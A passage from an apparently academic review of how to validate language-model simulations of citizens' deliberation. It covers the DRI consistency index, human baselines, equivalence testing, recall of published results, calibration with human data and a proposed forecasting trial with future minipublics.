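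Independent replication would also be valuable, because most of this evidence comes from a small group of connected researchers. Veri helped to develop the index, and Kreia Umbelino and Flechtner work at the same University of Zurich centre. Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2026) have released *deliberr*, a free software package that other researchers can use to calculate the DRI, run permutation tests and collect survey answers from language models.

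### Consistency or good judgment

A high DRI does not guarantee good judgment, or even sensible reasoning. Suppose two residents care most about the rainforest and want the road closed, while two others care most about access and want it paved. The two sides give exactly opposite answers to every question. Both correlations are 1 for residents on the same side and −1 for residents on opposite sides, so the DRI is a perfect 1. If the two sides swapped preferences, so that the rainforest's defenders wanted the road paved and the others wanted it closed, every correlation would stay the same, and so would the DRI.

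Flechtner counts it as an advantage that the index needs no outside view of which conclusions are right. This is reasonable for people, because few who love the rainforest would want it paved. But a validation study needs to find out whether agents link values to policies as people do. Comparing agents with people, as Kreia Umbelino and Veri did, would expose an agent that loves the rainforest and wants it paved. It would agree completely with some of the people on considerations and disagree completely with them on preferences, which produces the largest possible gap.

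A diversity score does not solve the problem either, since the two sides in the example are as far apart as they can be. A group of caricatures could score well on both measures before anyone spoke. This worry is realistic because Park and colleagues found that the attitudes of agents given only demographic profiles followed ideology much more closely than people's do.

Niemeyer and colleagues consider whether something other than joint reasoning could raise the DRI in human groups. If members conformed only on preferences, without agreeing more on considerations, the score would fall. Conformity on both would raise it, but in their data people who continued to disagree about both also became more consistent. Participants might also adopt the experts' whole way of looking at the issue, but Niemeyer and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the gains when a group has diverse perspectives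 and hears from several sides. A shared outlook is a much more plausible explanation for agents built on one model, because they may have one from the start.

A group can also be consistent but wrong. If everyone believes the road does no harm to the reef, and ranks the options accordingly, the DRI will be high even if the road is harming the reef. Checking facts and trade-offs requires other tests. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a chapter by Veri and colleagues that separates internal consistency from reasonableness. To be reasonable in this sense, a model has to balance competing aims, foresee objections and defend its conclusions much as human deliberators do.

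Flechtner acknowledges that the DRI measures a sign of reasoning and not the process behind it. It is also unclear how closely the DRI is related to the quality of discussion in human groups, and Niemeyer and colleagues suggest combining it with the DQI to find out. If human groups that discuss well usually gain in DRI, agents that discuss well without gaining depart from the human pattern. If the two are largely unrelated in people, Flechtner's finding that agents discuss well without gaining in DRI may be fairly ordinary.

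## How close a match must be

If the organisers of a minipublic had drawn different names in the same lottery, its final vote would probably have been somewhat different. The human-to-human baseline is how far two comparable human groups differ. Without it, nobody can tell whether a simulation that misses a panel's vote by six points has done badly or about as well as a second panel would have.

### Two panels on one question

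Some of the difference comes from the draw, and it is easy to calculate. Suppose panels of a certain kind would, on average, end with a share p in favour of a proposal. The result of one panel with n randomly chosen members then has a standard error, which is the typical size of its chance error, of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a panel of 150 members with an expected approval rate of 50%, the standard error of the approval rate is 4.1 points. The standard error of the difference between two such panels is √2 times as large, or 5.8 points. About 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero, so two panels can differ by about 11 points by chance alone. One could approve the proposal with 55% support while the other rejected it with 45%. Two citizens' juries of 20 people could differ by 31 points.

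Small-group discussion probably widens the range, because people at the same table hear the same arguments and may change their opinions in the same way. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people at a table and ρ is how alike their final opinions are, from 0 (no more alike than those of people at different tables) to 1 (identical). With tables of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the variance is multiplied by 1.9, which widens the range for two panels of 150 from 11 points to about 16. Balancing the draw by age, sex and region narrows the range.

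A large simulation should have to match a panel more closely than a second panel would. The average of thousands of agents has almost no chance error of its own, so an unbiased simulation would typically miss a panel of 150 by 4.1 points, while a second panel of the same size would typically miss it by 5.8. A simulation that always overstated support by 4.1 points would also typically miss by √(4.1² + 4.1²), or 5.8 points, so it would match as well as a second panel despite its bias. That bias would remain after the chance errors cancelled out over many panels.

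Only real parallel panels can show how much groups differ for reasons other than the random draw of members, and there is little evidence from them. Johnson, Black and Morrell (2022), in *Mini-Public Replication*, observe that scholars of deliberation have made too little use of replication. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, come close to such a comparison. They analysed three citizens' juries in Scotland that met at around the same time, in a standard format, to decide on principles for wind farm development. One place already had a wind farm, another had one planned, and the third had neither. The jurors filled in questionnaires at the start and after the information, reflection and deliberation phases.

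In all three juries, the information phase changed opinions most, but the size and direction of the changes depended on who sat on the jury and where it met. A simulation could therefore match one jury and miss another with the same question and format. Thompson and colleagues chose places that differed, so their results can't show how far two juries in the same place would have diverged.

Planning cells, a format developed to involve citizens in urban planning, could provide a cleaner comparison. Hendriks (2005) describes the format as a series of four-day deliberations that run concurrently. According to the University of Wuppertal's *Planning Cell*, each cell has at least 25 participants, who also vote individually. If the organisers kept each cell's votes separate, a researcher could measure how far the cells disagreed. The public data from *DEBATE*, the study of recorded four-person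 conversations, would allow a similar comparison on a smaller scale, because its 697 groups discussed only 107 topics, so many groups shared a topic.

### Predictions a simulation has to beat

A close match is unimpressive if a much simpler method would have done as well. The simplest is the no-change rule, which predicts that people will end with the opinions they started with. A rule that uses slightly more information shifts everyone by the average effect of past events. If four earlier panels on local transport moved towards the cheaper option by 6, 2, 5 and −1 points, it predicts a move of 3 points in the fifth. This rule needs a direction that means the same thing in every event, such as towards the cheaper option or towards the other party. It would have suited America in One Room if earlier events had also brought partisans closer together.

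On the share of decided Shin-Kori members who favoured resuming construction, the no-change rule was off by about two points, and even a guess of 50% would have beaten all six simulations. But that share leaves out the undecided, who fell from 35.8% of the panel before any information to 3.3% at the end. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* also reports how far each simulation was from the full three-way result, measured as the percentage of answers that would have to change to make the two results equal. The same measure can be worked out for simple rules:

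| Prediction | Resume | Halt | Undecided | Distance from final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's final result | 57.2 | 39.5 | 3.3 | |
| No change | 36.6 | 27.6 | 35.8 | 33 |
| Undecided members split like the rest | 57.0 | 43.0 | 0 | 4 |
| Six simulations | | | 0 to 27 | 13 to 29 |

On this measure, every simulation is more accurate than the no-change rule, because most of the agents, like most of the people, made up their minds. None is nearly as accurate as the rule that divides the undecided in the same proportions as everyone else, as pollsters have long done. That rule does almost as well as a second sample from the same distribution would, since Jang and colleagues put the typical distance between two such samples at 3 points. But this is only one event, and it is easy to pick a winning rule afterward, so researchers should name the rival predictions before seeing the result.

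The rival predictions should also use the same information as the simulation. The two Shin-Kori rules use the panel's first survey, whereas the agents in the main simulations were given only their respondents' demographic details and party. If a council has already surveyed its residents, it can apply the no-change rule, and a simulation is worth running only if it predicts better than that rule. If the council has no survey, the simulation should be compared with an even split or the result of a national poll.

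Simple rules are also hard to beat in experiments on persuasion. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed Hewitt and colleagues' GPT-4 predictions for 70 American survey experiments. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had hypotheses. Yet GPT-4's average squared error was only 10% lower than that of a rule that always predicts no effect. Rescaling its predictions by a factor estimated from the other experiments increased the reduction to 66%. Like Park and colleagues' agents, GPT-4 was therefore good at ranking the effects but poor at predicting their size, though using human results from the other experiments corrected much of the error in size.

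### "No significant difference" is not a match

Finding no significant difference between a simulation and people does not show that the two agree, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Researchers often report such results, and readers take them as evidence of agreement. Suppose a simulation ends 3 points below a human panel and the standard error of the difference is 2.5. The 95% interval runs from −7.9 to 1.9. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes an error of 7 points.

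In an equivalence test, the researcher fixes a margin in advance and claims a match only if the whole 90% interval lies within it. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. Here the 90% interval runs from −7.1 to 1.1, so the test does not show equivalence within a margin of 3 points either way. No result could have shown it with a standard error of 2.5, because the interval would extend 4.1 points on each side even if the measured difference were zero.

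A small sample makes it easier to find no significant difference between a simulation and people, but harder to show that they are equivalent. The similar AQuA scores of Flechtner's agents and the Europolis participants are therefore not yet evidence that the two are equivalent. Conversely, a simulation that is off by 1 point, with a standard error of 0.4, differs significantly from people but is well within an equivalence margin of 3 points.

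Shao and colleagues also tried to reproduce an experiment in which groups of five had to pool facts that only some of their members knew. An AI facilitator helped the human groups bring up 2.9 more facts out of 30. In groups of agents based on a Qwen model, it added 1.4. The difference between the two effects was not significant (95% interval −3.4 to 0.3). But the agents would pass an equivalence test only with a margin of at least 3.1 facts, which is larger than the human effect.

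No number of extra agents can solve this problem. The smallest margin within which a separately run simulation can show equivalence is

1.645 × the standard error of the human result,

which Shao and colleagues call the precision floor. For the vote of a 150-member panel it is 6.7 points. To have any chance of showing a match within 3 points, a researcher would need a panel of more than 750, and the simulation would have to be almost perfect. This applies to claims about what panels of the same kind would decide. Anyone who only wants to know whether a simulation reproduced the votes of 150 particular people can simply count them, but a council needs a simulation for people who have not deliberated yet.

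Passing an equivalence test may still say little about the simulation. A rule that always predicts no effect will pass whenever

size of the human effect + 1.645 × its standard error < margin.

Before running any agents, researchers can check how many comparisons would pass if they predicted no effect every time. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, this no-effect rule passed on 72 of the 156 comparisons, and GPT-4 passed on 58. The rule also passed on 42 of GPT-4's 58. The other 16 are the evidence that GPT-4's predictions responded to what the experiments told people. That is many more than the 1.6 that Shao and colleagues would expect from random noise, but much weaker evidence than 58 passes would suggest.

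Their own simulation of an experiment on climate attitudes has the same problem. Telling Americans that 79% of their fellow citizens think people should try to fight global warming had almost no effect on their intentions to speak out (0.007 standard deviations). Claude Sonnet 5.5's personas matched this within the margin, but so did two models whose effects were in the opposite direction. The message changed people's beliefs about others by 0.35 standard deviations, but it changed the beliefs of Sonnet's personas by less than a fifth as much (0.065).

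How often a simulation and a human study agree on significance is also a poor measure of how well they match. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a replication of 156 psychology and management studies in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human result was not significant. Most published findings are significant effects, so a simulation that produces significant effects nearly everywhere will agree with most of them.

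### One event is one observation

The standard errors so far depend on the number of people, so they account for chance in who was selected but not for other things that vary between events. All the Shin-Kori members heard the same experts in the same week. If one speaker was unusually persuasive, or a story about nuclear safety was in the news, all the members' opinions may have shifted in the same direction. A panel of 500 therefore provides 500 observations of individual opinion but only one of how a group deliberates on that issue.

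Suppose that an event's result would vary with a standard deviation of 5 points if it were repeated with different speakers and moderators. A single panel of 500, which has a sampling error of 2.2 points, would then have a standard error of √(5² + 2.2²), or about 5.5 points. Recruiting 5,000 people instead would reduce this only to 5.0. Dividing the 500 among ten separate events would reduce it to 2.7, because the differences between events partly cancel out. The intervals that Jang and colleagues report for Shin-Kori account for variation in who is drawn for the panel, but no method could estimate from a single event how much the result would vary if the event were held again.

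Likewise, running the simulation a thousand times gives a very precise estimate of what the agents do, but no new information about people.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compares simulated groups with 100 human groups that discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started from a real participant's first answer, and each group counted as one observation. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51% ended in full agreement. When a DeepSeek model replayed these groups, 85% ended in full agreement in its chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. The 34-point gap between the human groups and the chat mode has a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The interval is wide, but all of it is above zero, which is strong evidence that the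 agents agreed too often.

The human figure depends on how researchers count people who stay silent. Shao found full agreement in 24% of all 100 groups when he used every member's last recorded choice, and 57% when he left out members who never posted. The agents almost never stayed silent. A simulation that reached full agreement in 55% of groups would be 31 percentage points from the human figure by the first count but only 2 points from it by the second, so researchers need to choose the scoring rule as well as the margin in advance. The puzzle has a correct answer, which most policy questions lack, so these percentages may not carry over to a minipublic.

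### Which level has to match

A simulation can be equivalent to people on one measure and far off on another. In the same study, groups based on Qwen3-14B improved their accuracy about as often as the human groups (38% and 41%), but they reached full agreement in 66% of cases, compared with 24% for people when silent members were counted. The simulation would therefore be adequate for estimating how often discussion helps, but it would greatly understate how often dissent survives.

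Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, examined several levels at once, using data from a large experiment in which people repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In each round, a player either cooperates or defects. A player earns more by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating, but two cooperators do much better than two defectors. The researchers put language models in the same networks and told each agent what its neighbours had done in the last round.

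Of nine models, Llama 4 came closest to the average human cooperation rate. The researchers selected it for that reason, so its agreement with the human average is partly a result of the selection. Its groups also reproduced the overall human pattern, with cooperation falling early and then levelling off. In a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average and the agents in 29%. The agents matched the spread between individuals much less closely, with a standard deviation of 7 points, compared with 17 among people.

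The agents also followed different decision rules from people. People's willingness to cooperate rose steadily with the share of their neighbours who had just cooperated. The agents often responded more steeply, and in the grid those that had just defected became less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players improved some of the results, but the agents' decision rules still differed from people's.

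Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also tested a simple baseline in which each player cooperates at random, at the average human rate. In the network where people had different numbers of neighbours, the spread of cooperation among these random players was closer to the human spread than the agents' was. The random players had some advantage because they started with the correct average, but the result still shows that we can learn little about individuals from an average.

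The lesson about levels also applies to deliberation, even though the game involved no conversation. A match on the average may be enough to forecast the final vote under conditions much like those of past panels. Predicting the effect of a new briefing or a different membership also requires a match in the decision rules. In the grid, for example, making the neighbours more cooperative could have opposite effects on an agent and a person. Predicting what a particular resident would conclude requires a match for that resident, and the natural standard is how consistently people repeat their own answers.

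### Who should set the margin

The people who will act on the result are best placed to set the margin, because they know the consequences of an error. Residents who would bear those consequences also have a claim to be consulted. The simulation's designer benefits from a wide margin, so should not choose it. A statistician can say whether the human data are precise enough to test a given margin, but not whether the margin is acceptable.

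The accuracy a simulation needs can be worked out from the decision it will inform. Suppose a council will close a street to cars if most residents would support this after deliberating. If it acts only when simulated support is at least 60%, it can tolerate an overstatement of almost ten points, because real support would still be above half. If it acts on any simulated majority, an overstatement of two points could lead it to close the street without majority support. The council can therefore use a less accurate simulation if it requires a larger simulated majority, though it will then reject some proposals that most residents would have supported. If closing a street against residents' wishes is worse than leaving it open against their wishes, the permitted error should be smaller for overstatements of support than for understatements.

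Conventional margins are a poor substitute for margins based on the intended use. The margin of 0.2 standard deviations in the reanalysis of GPT-4's predictions comes from a textbook definition of a small effect, not from a decision that someone had to make. Shao and colleagues say that a margin should come from the intended use, and that how to derive one from the consequences of error still needs research.

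The margin should reflect how much error the decision can tolerate, even if two human panels could differ by more. It would be unfair to fault a simulation for failing to predict chance differences between panels. But if two panels can differ by 11 points and the council's decision can tolerate an error of only 5, an 11-point margin is too wide, and a single panel of 150 people is also too unreliable to guide the decision. A claim about how much deliberation changes opinions needs an even tighter margin. If deliberation moved people by 2 points, a simulation in which nobody changed their mind could pass with a 3-point margin.

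Researchers must choose the margin before they see the simulation's results. With a fixed margin, random noise would be expected to pass and the no-effect rule to fail on fewer than two of the 156 comparisons. When Shao and colleagues allowed a different margin for each comparison, chosen after reading the predictions, the expected number rose to 49.

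## What would justify relying on a simulation in a new case

A council wants a simulation because it has no minipublic on its question, but researchers can only check a simulation against minipublics that have taken place. If the council held one to check the simulation, it would no longer need the simulation.

Weather forecasters face a similar difficulty. Nobody can check tomorrow's forecast today, yet it is reasonable to trust a method that was right on most earlier days. But forecasters have thousands of earlier days to learn from, while researchers have compared simulated and human deliberation in only a few cases. A council that relies on a simulation is in effect accepting this argument:

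1. The simulation matched human deliberation in the cases where researchers compared the two.
2. It did not match merely because the model already knew the results.
3. The new case resembles the tested cases in whatever affects the simulation's accuracy.
4. The council is running the same simulation that the researchers tested.
5. Therefore the simulation will probably match what people would conclude in the new case.

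The first premise is false for the simulations of America in One Room and Shin-Kori. A better simulation might make it true, but the council would still need the other premises to be true.

### From tested cases to a new one

A short run of successes proves less than it seems to. Suppose a simulation comes close enough in all of n tests, and the tests are a random sample of the cases people want to use it for. With 95% confidence, its failure rate in other cases could still be as high as

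1 − 0.05^(1/n).

That is 45% after five successes and 14% after twenty. If the researchers picked cases for convenience, the true rate could be higher still.

Hullman and colleagues describe a method in which researchers list every case they want to draw conclusions about, choose a random sample, and compare the simulation with people on those cases. A city that expects 40 planning questions over the next few years could hold real panels on eight of them, chosen at random, and use the simulation's errors there to estimate its errors on the other 32. This avoids the circularity, but the city has to pay for eight panels and learns nothing about questions that aren't on the list.

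Without random selection, someone has to argue that the new case is similar enough to the tested ones, and our intuitions about similarity come from people. A person who can explain what a metaphor is can usually recognise one, but language models sometimes explain the concept correctly and then fail to recognise examples. A simulation's good result on wind farms is therefore weaker evidence about solar farms than a human expert's would be. In the replication of 156 psychology and management studies that Hullman and colleagues discuss, the share of main effects that the models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% when the study concerned a socially sensitive topic such as race or gender. Many of the questions that councils would like to put to a minipublic are also sensitive.

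A new population raises the same doubt. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that models can be less accurate about older people, historically disadvantaged groups and others who are poorly represented on the internet. Larooij and Törnberg (2026), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, write that models may also behave erratically in situations unlike those in their training data, which is a problem when simulating events with little precedent. Rountree and Gastil's health official, who simulates a deliberation about a new virus, would face this risk.

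The fourth premise fails if the company that runs the model replaces it. Of the five models that Wali and Tayyab tested, one showed a reversal, three overshot and one barely moved, so a test of one model is weak evidence about another. Before switching, the council could run both versions on the new question. If the results differ widely, the evidence about the old model doesn't carry over to the new one, while agreement is some reason to think it does.

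Small changes to a prompt can affect results as much as a change of model. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and described the same strategic persona in either a paragraph or a bulleted list. GPT-5.2's agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. If a council employee reformatted the personas in a validated simulation, the validation might therefore no longer apply.

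### Three ways to combine simulations with human evidence

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three strategies for validating simulated studies. In *validate-then-simulate*, researchers show that a simulation resembles people in one setting and then treat simulated and human participants as interchangeable in a related setting. The council's argument has this form. In *simulate-then-validate*, researchers use simulations to decide which human studies to run and draw their conclusions from the human studies. In *statistical calibration*, researchers collect some human data on the question itself and use it to correct the simulation.

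A small average error is not enough to treat simulated and human participants as interchangeable, because errors about tenants and owners can cancel out in the total and still distort the gap between them. Hullman and colleagues, drawing on econometric work by Ludwig and others, conclude that the errors must not change any average the analysis depends on. They cite a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of items correctly, yet an estimate based on its labels was off by about 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

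Relying on a simulation in a new case also requires that the model was not trained on any of the cases used to test it, since otherwise its test results will overstate how well it performs elsewhere. Researchers can check this for models with public training data, but the companies behind the largest models generally disclose only the date at which the data ends. It is even harder to establish that the simulation's errors are harmless, and a researcher who could be sure of this would already know enough about people not to need the simulation.

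Simulate-then-validate is safer because the simulation's results are tested on people before anyone relies on them. An organiser might simulate ten versions of a briefing, then try the two most promising on residents. In one set of experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, simulations of social situations such as bargaining got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and the two failures were among the smaller effects.

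Even so, a simulation that predicts effects for most briefings is little help in choosing which ones to test. Suppose 10 of 100 possible briefings would really change people's views, and a simulation detects 81% of real effects but also reports an effect for 83% of the briefings that have none. (These are the highest rates from the replication of 156 studies.) It would select about 83 briefings, of which about 8 work. That is about the same share as in the original 100, so the organiser would do no better testing these than testing briefings chosen at random. Hullman and colleagues suggest that researchers routinely publish their simulations' predictions alongside the human results, which would gradually show how useful such screening is.

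### What calibration can repair

Calibration is easiest to follow with an example. A researcher wants to know how a briefing changes residents' support for a policy. She surveys 100 residents before and after they read it, builds an agent for each of them, and builds another 10,000 agents from the profiles of other residents. A common formula for the corrected estimate is

H − λ(A − B),

where H is the average change among the 100 residents, A is the average among their agents, and B is the average among the other agents. The weight λ determines how much the agents count.

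Suppose the residents' support falls by 0.2 points, while their agents' support rises by 0.5 and the other agents' rises by 0.6. With λ set to 1, the estimate is −0.2 − (0.5 − 0.6), or −0.1. The estimate's direction comes from the residents, so it is right even though the agents' support moved the wrong way. The agents' results only suggest that these 100 residents may be slightly more inclined to lose support than residents in general.

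How much the agents help depends on whether each agent's change tracks that of its human. If r is the correlation between the two, then even an unlimited number of agents makes n people worth only

n/(1 − r²)

people when estimating an average. With a correlation of 0.2, which is what Peng and colleagues found for digital twins' answers, 100 people become worth about 104. Gains in practice have been similarly modest. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones in a study of moral dilemmas made the sample worth at most 11,275 human decisions, and that the gain in two large social surveys was at most 14%.

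A simulation that gets the direction of change wrong can still be informative. If every agent's change is too high by the same amount, calibration removes the error completely. If agents' support rises most where people's falls most, the best λ is negative, and the agents still improve the estimate. But on questions about the other party, GPT-5.1's personas moved in the opposite direction from their humans about half the time. If the sizes of their changes were as weakly related to the humans' changes as the directions were, the best λ would be close to zero, and the researcher's estimate would depend almost entirely on her 100 residents.

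Calibration cannot help a council that has no human data on its question. The council might borrow a correction from an earlier topic, but that assumes the error is the same on both. Suppose a simulation predicted a rise of 0.5 on the earlier topic when people's support fell by 0.2, so the council subtracts 0.7 from its next prediction. If the simulation correctly predicts a rise of 0.3 on the new topic, the corrected prediction is a fall of 0.4. GPT-5.1 moved the wrong way on most of the questions about the other party but on only about a quarter of the policy proposals, so a correction learned from the party questions could easily make its policy predictions worse. Rescaling exaggerated predictions is less risky, but multiplying by a positive number cannot correct a prediction that has the wrong direction.

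Deliberation increases the amount of human data needed for calibration, because members of the same group are not independent observations and the researcher needs many human groups to estimate the simulation's error. Hullman and colleagues ask whether someone with enough human data for calibration would be just as happy to use that data alone. A council that had already held twenty discussions on its question might well be happy to rely on those discussions without a simulation.

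### Checks that need little or no human data

Researchers can rule out some simulations before anyone pays for a comparison with people. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two inexpensive tests for simulated answers on rating scales: the answers must be logically consistent, and they must agree with the basic expectations of people who know the subject. Neumann and colleagues applied the tests to nine models on a task related to content moderation and fact-checking. They tried personas with a backstory, further training, and examples in the prompt, but no model passed both tests with any method. An earlier version of the paper (2025) also tested whether the answers stayed stable when the prompt changed.

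These tests would be easy to adapt to a simulated minipublic. An agent that supports closing a street to all traffic on Sundays should not oppose closing it to lorries that day, unless it can give a reason. Someone who works with local tenants could write down beforehand which proposals the tenants are likely to favour. Expectations about how opinions will *change* are less reliable. The results of America in One Room surprised its organisers, so a test based on their expectations might have rejected an accurate simulation.

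Ye and colleagues ask for a more systematic robustness audit, in which researchers vary a simulation's design and report which findings hold. They distinguish changes that alter the situation from changes that only alter its description. A panel with more tenants may reach a different decision for good reasons, in which case the researcher should limit the claim to panels with a particular composition. If the decision changes when the personas are written as lists instead of paragraphs, the difference is an artefact of the simulation. Researchers register the variations in advance, along with what would count as the same finding. They then classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. The audit should be most demanding when someone wants to use the simulation to evaluate a policy.

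Failing an audit is stronger evidence against a simulation than passing is in its favor, because a robust result can still be wrong. All six models in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* ended with a majority for halting construction at Shin-Kori, the opposite of what the panel decided. An audit that only compared models would not have revealed the error. DeepSeek's stability in the Prisoner's Dilemma likewise doesn't show that its agents cooperate as often as people would.

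Larooij and Törnberg set a minimal standard for purpose, evidence and robustness. They require researchers to test the outcome or mechanism that the model is meant to inform, to use human data or benchmarks registered in advance instead of relying on plausibility alone, and to report several runs. The 35 studies they reviewed used five kinds of validation: judgments by people or language models, comparison with well-known social patterns, comparison with similar models, comparison with human data, and checks of internal consistency. Only comparison with human data directly tests whether a simulation matches people. But even a study that met the whole standard could compare the simulation with an event whose result was in the model's training data.

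### Recall of published results

Researchers have mostly tested simulations on events that are already over. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) object in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that reproducing a known result is retrodiction, which does not show that a simulation can predict. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared a model's predictions with human results on scenarios new to the model.

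For their check with a made-up plant, Jang and colleagues changed "Shin-Kori units 5 and 6" to "Garam units 1 and 2", removed the date and replaced nearby place names. These are the percentages in favour of resuming construction, among agents that chose a side:

| | Before information, real name | Before information, fictional name | After discussion, real name | After discussion, fictional name |
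|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 42.8 | 44.2 | 37.3 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 43.2 | 45.0 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 27.7 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 14.5 | 30.6 | 30.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.1 | 36.9 | 20.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 90.4 | 43.0 | 43.2 |

The panel's own figures were 57.0% and 59.2%. No model came more than two points closer to the final result under the fictional name, but before reading anything, the agents of five models were 4 to 26 points less favourable to resuming construction when the plant was fictional. We would expect this if the real name led the models to draw on the panel's decision, although it could also have led them to draw on other facts about the plant.

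The test would matter more for a simulation that had matched the panel. If the match disappeared under the fictional name, the researchers would have good reason to suspect recall. If it survived, they couldn't rule recall out, because the summaries still mentioned Fukushima, Gyeongju and the Yangsan fault and kept the original figures.

Published data also become less useful as a test over time, because future models may have learned from both the data and the papers about them. This could affect the diagnostic that Wali and Tayyab advise people to run before trusting personas, since it relies on the freely available America in One Room data.

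To avoid testing a model on results it has already seen, researchers can use events that took place after its training data ended. This takes little effort because the events have already happened, but researchers have to trust the company's stated cutoff date, and they can still adjust the prompt until the simulation gives the known answer. Registering predictions before a real event prevents both problems. The researchers give the complete results of the simulation to a third party before the minipublic meets, and cannot change them afterwards. They must register every event they try to predict, because a team that published only its successes could make a poor simulation look good.

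### What each use needs

Using a simulation to train facilitators would be justified if practice with simulated participants made people better at facilitating real ones. Researchers could test this without a minipublic by randomly assigning 60 trainees to practise with a simulation, practise with human role-players or read a manual. Each trainee would then run a real discussion, and its members would rate the facilitation without knowing how the trainee had prepared. Trainees who had picked up habits that work only on simulated participants, such as assuming that one polite invitation will get a quiet person talking, should receive lower ratings.

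Jang and colleagues suggest that simulations may be better suited to surfacing arguments than to representing a public, and that the two uses need different tests. In their debates, GPT-6-sol's agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole discussion. That is evidence of variety, but the human data covered only opinions, so they couldn't check whether people would give these reasons.

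A direct test would compare a simulation's arguments with those from a later minipublic. If the members raised 40 arguments and the simulation had produced 30 of them, it covered 75%. The ten it missed may be the most informative result, especially if most came from the same group of residents. Researchers should also ask the model for a plain list of arguments, because simulating a discussion does not improve coverage if the list covers as many. Anyone who claims that a simulation has found all the main objections needs evidence of this kind.

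Relying on a simulation to forecast a panel's result requires evidence that it accurately predicted several other deliberations before they took place. The evidence should cover whatever the council wants to know, including how much disagreement will remain if that matters to its decision. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half explicitly assessed how much behaviour varied. Most of those that did reported less variation than among people. The review advises researchers to claim only broad, group-level patterns when their agents vary too little.

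Replacing a panel with a simulation requires the most evidence. A panel can propose options that nobody had suggested and explain its recommendations, so predicting its votes accurately would not be enough. The council would also not notice the simulation's errors without a human result to compare, so it would need to keep holding real panels on a random selection of its questions. To show with 95% confidence that the simulation fails on fewer than one question in 20, the council would need 59 successful tests in a row. Those tests would still not settle whether replacing the panel is legitimate.

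### A trial with future minipublics

Researchers could test forecasting without paying for new minipublics by attaching a trial to events that organisers already plan to hold. A trial with twelve events might work as follows:

1. **Choosing events.** The researchers list upcoming minipublics of about 150 members that will vote on a specific proposal, and choose twelve at random.
2. **Sealing predictions.** They fix the model version, the prompts and the number of runs. Before each event, they deposit one forecast made without any survey of the members and another that uses the members' first survey.
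3. **Human groups.** The organisers recruit more people than they need and assign them at random to the panel, to a group that reads the briefing and writes about it alone, or to a group that only answers the surveys. In a few places, they also hold a second panel.
4. **Simulated groups.** The researchers run agents under the same conditions, including a sealed monologue, and repeat the simulation with several rewordings of the prompt that they registered beforehand.
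5. **Rival forecasts.** They also register the prediction that nobody will change their mind, a prediction based on past events, and the model's answer when they simply ask it what the panel will decide.

The councils that would use the forecasts should set the margins before the trial starts. A margin of five points for each event would be too strict, because a panel of 150 has a standard error of about four points, so even a perfect simulation would miss by more than five points about one time in five. Ten points is more realistic, and would suit a council that acts only when simulated support reaches 60%. The councils could set a tighter margin of five points for the average error over all twelve events, which would reveal a consistent bias. If the errors had a standard deviation of six points, the simulation would pass this equivalence test only if its average error was below about two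 points.

The researchers could register these criteria:

| | Counts for the simulation | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Final vote | Within ten points in all twelve events | Off by more than ten points in three or more |
| Rival forecasts | Smaller errors than every rival | Some rival does at least as well |
| Direction of change | Right in nearly every event where the panel clearly moved | Wrong about as often as right |
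| Effect of discussion | Discussion and writing alone differ by about as much for agents as for people | Discussion matters for people but not for agents |
| Rewording | The same majority with every version of the prompt | The majority depends on the version |

One or two misses on the final vote would be inconclusive, but an accurate simulation would rarely miss three times, even if discussion at shared tables nearly doubled the variance of the panels' results. Even after twelve successes, the failure rate could be as high as 22%, so that record would support using the simulation as one source of advice but not as a replacement for panels.

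Some combinations of results would justify a narrower use. If the forecasts were accurate but discussion affected only the human groups, a council could use the simulation to predict the vote of an ordinary panel, but not to decide how to organise the discussion. If asking the model directly predicted the vote just as well, the council could skip the simulated discussion.

If most of the panels hardly changed their minds, as at Shin-Kori, the trial could not show whether the simulation predicts change. The researchers should therefore decide in advance how many of the twelve panels must clearly change their minds, and add events until that many have.
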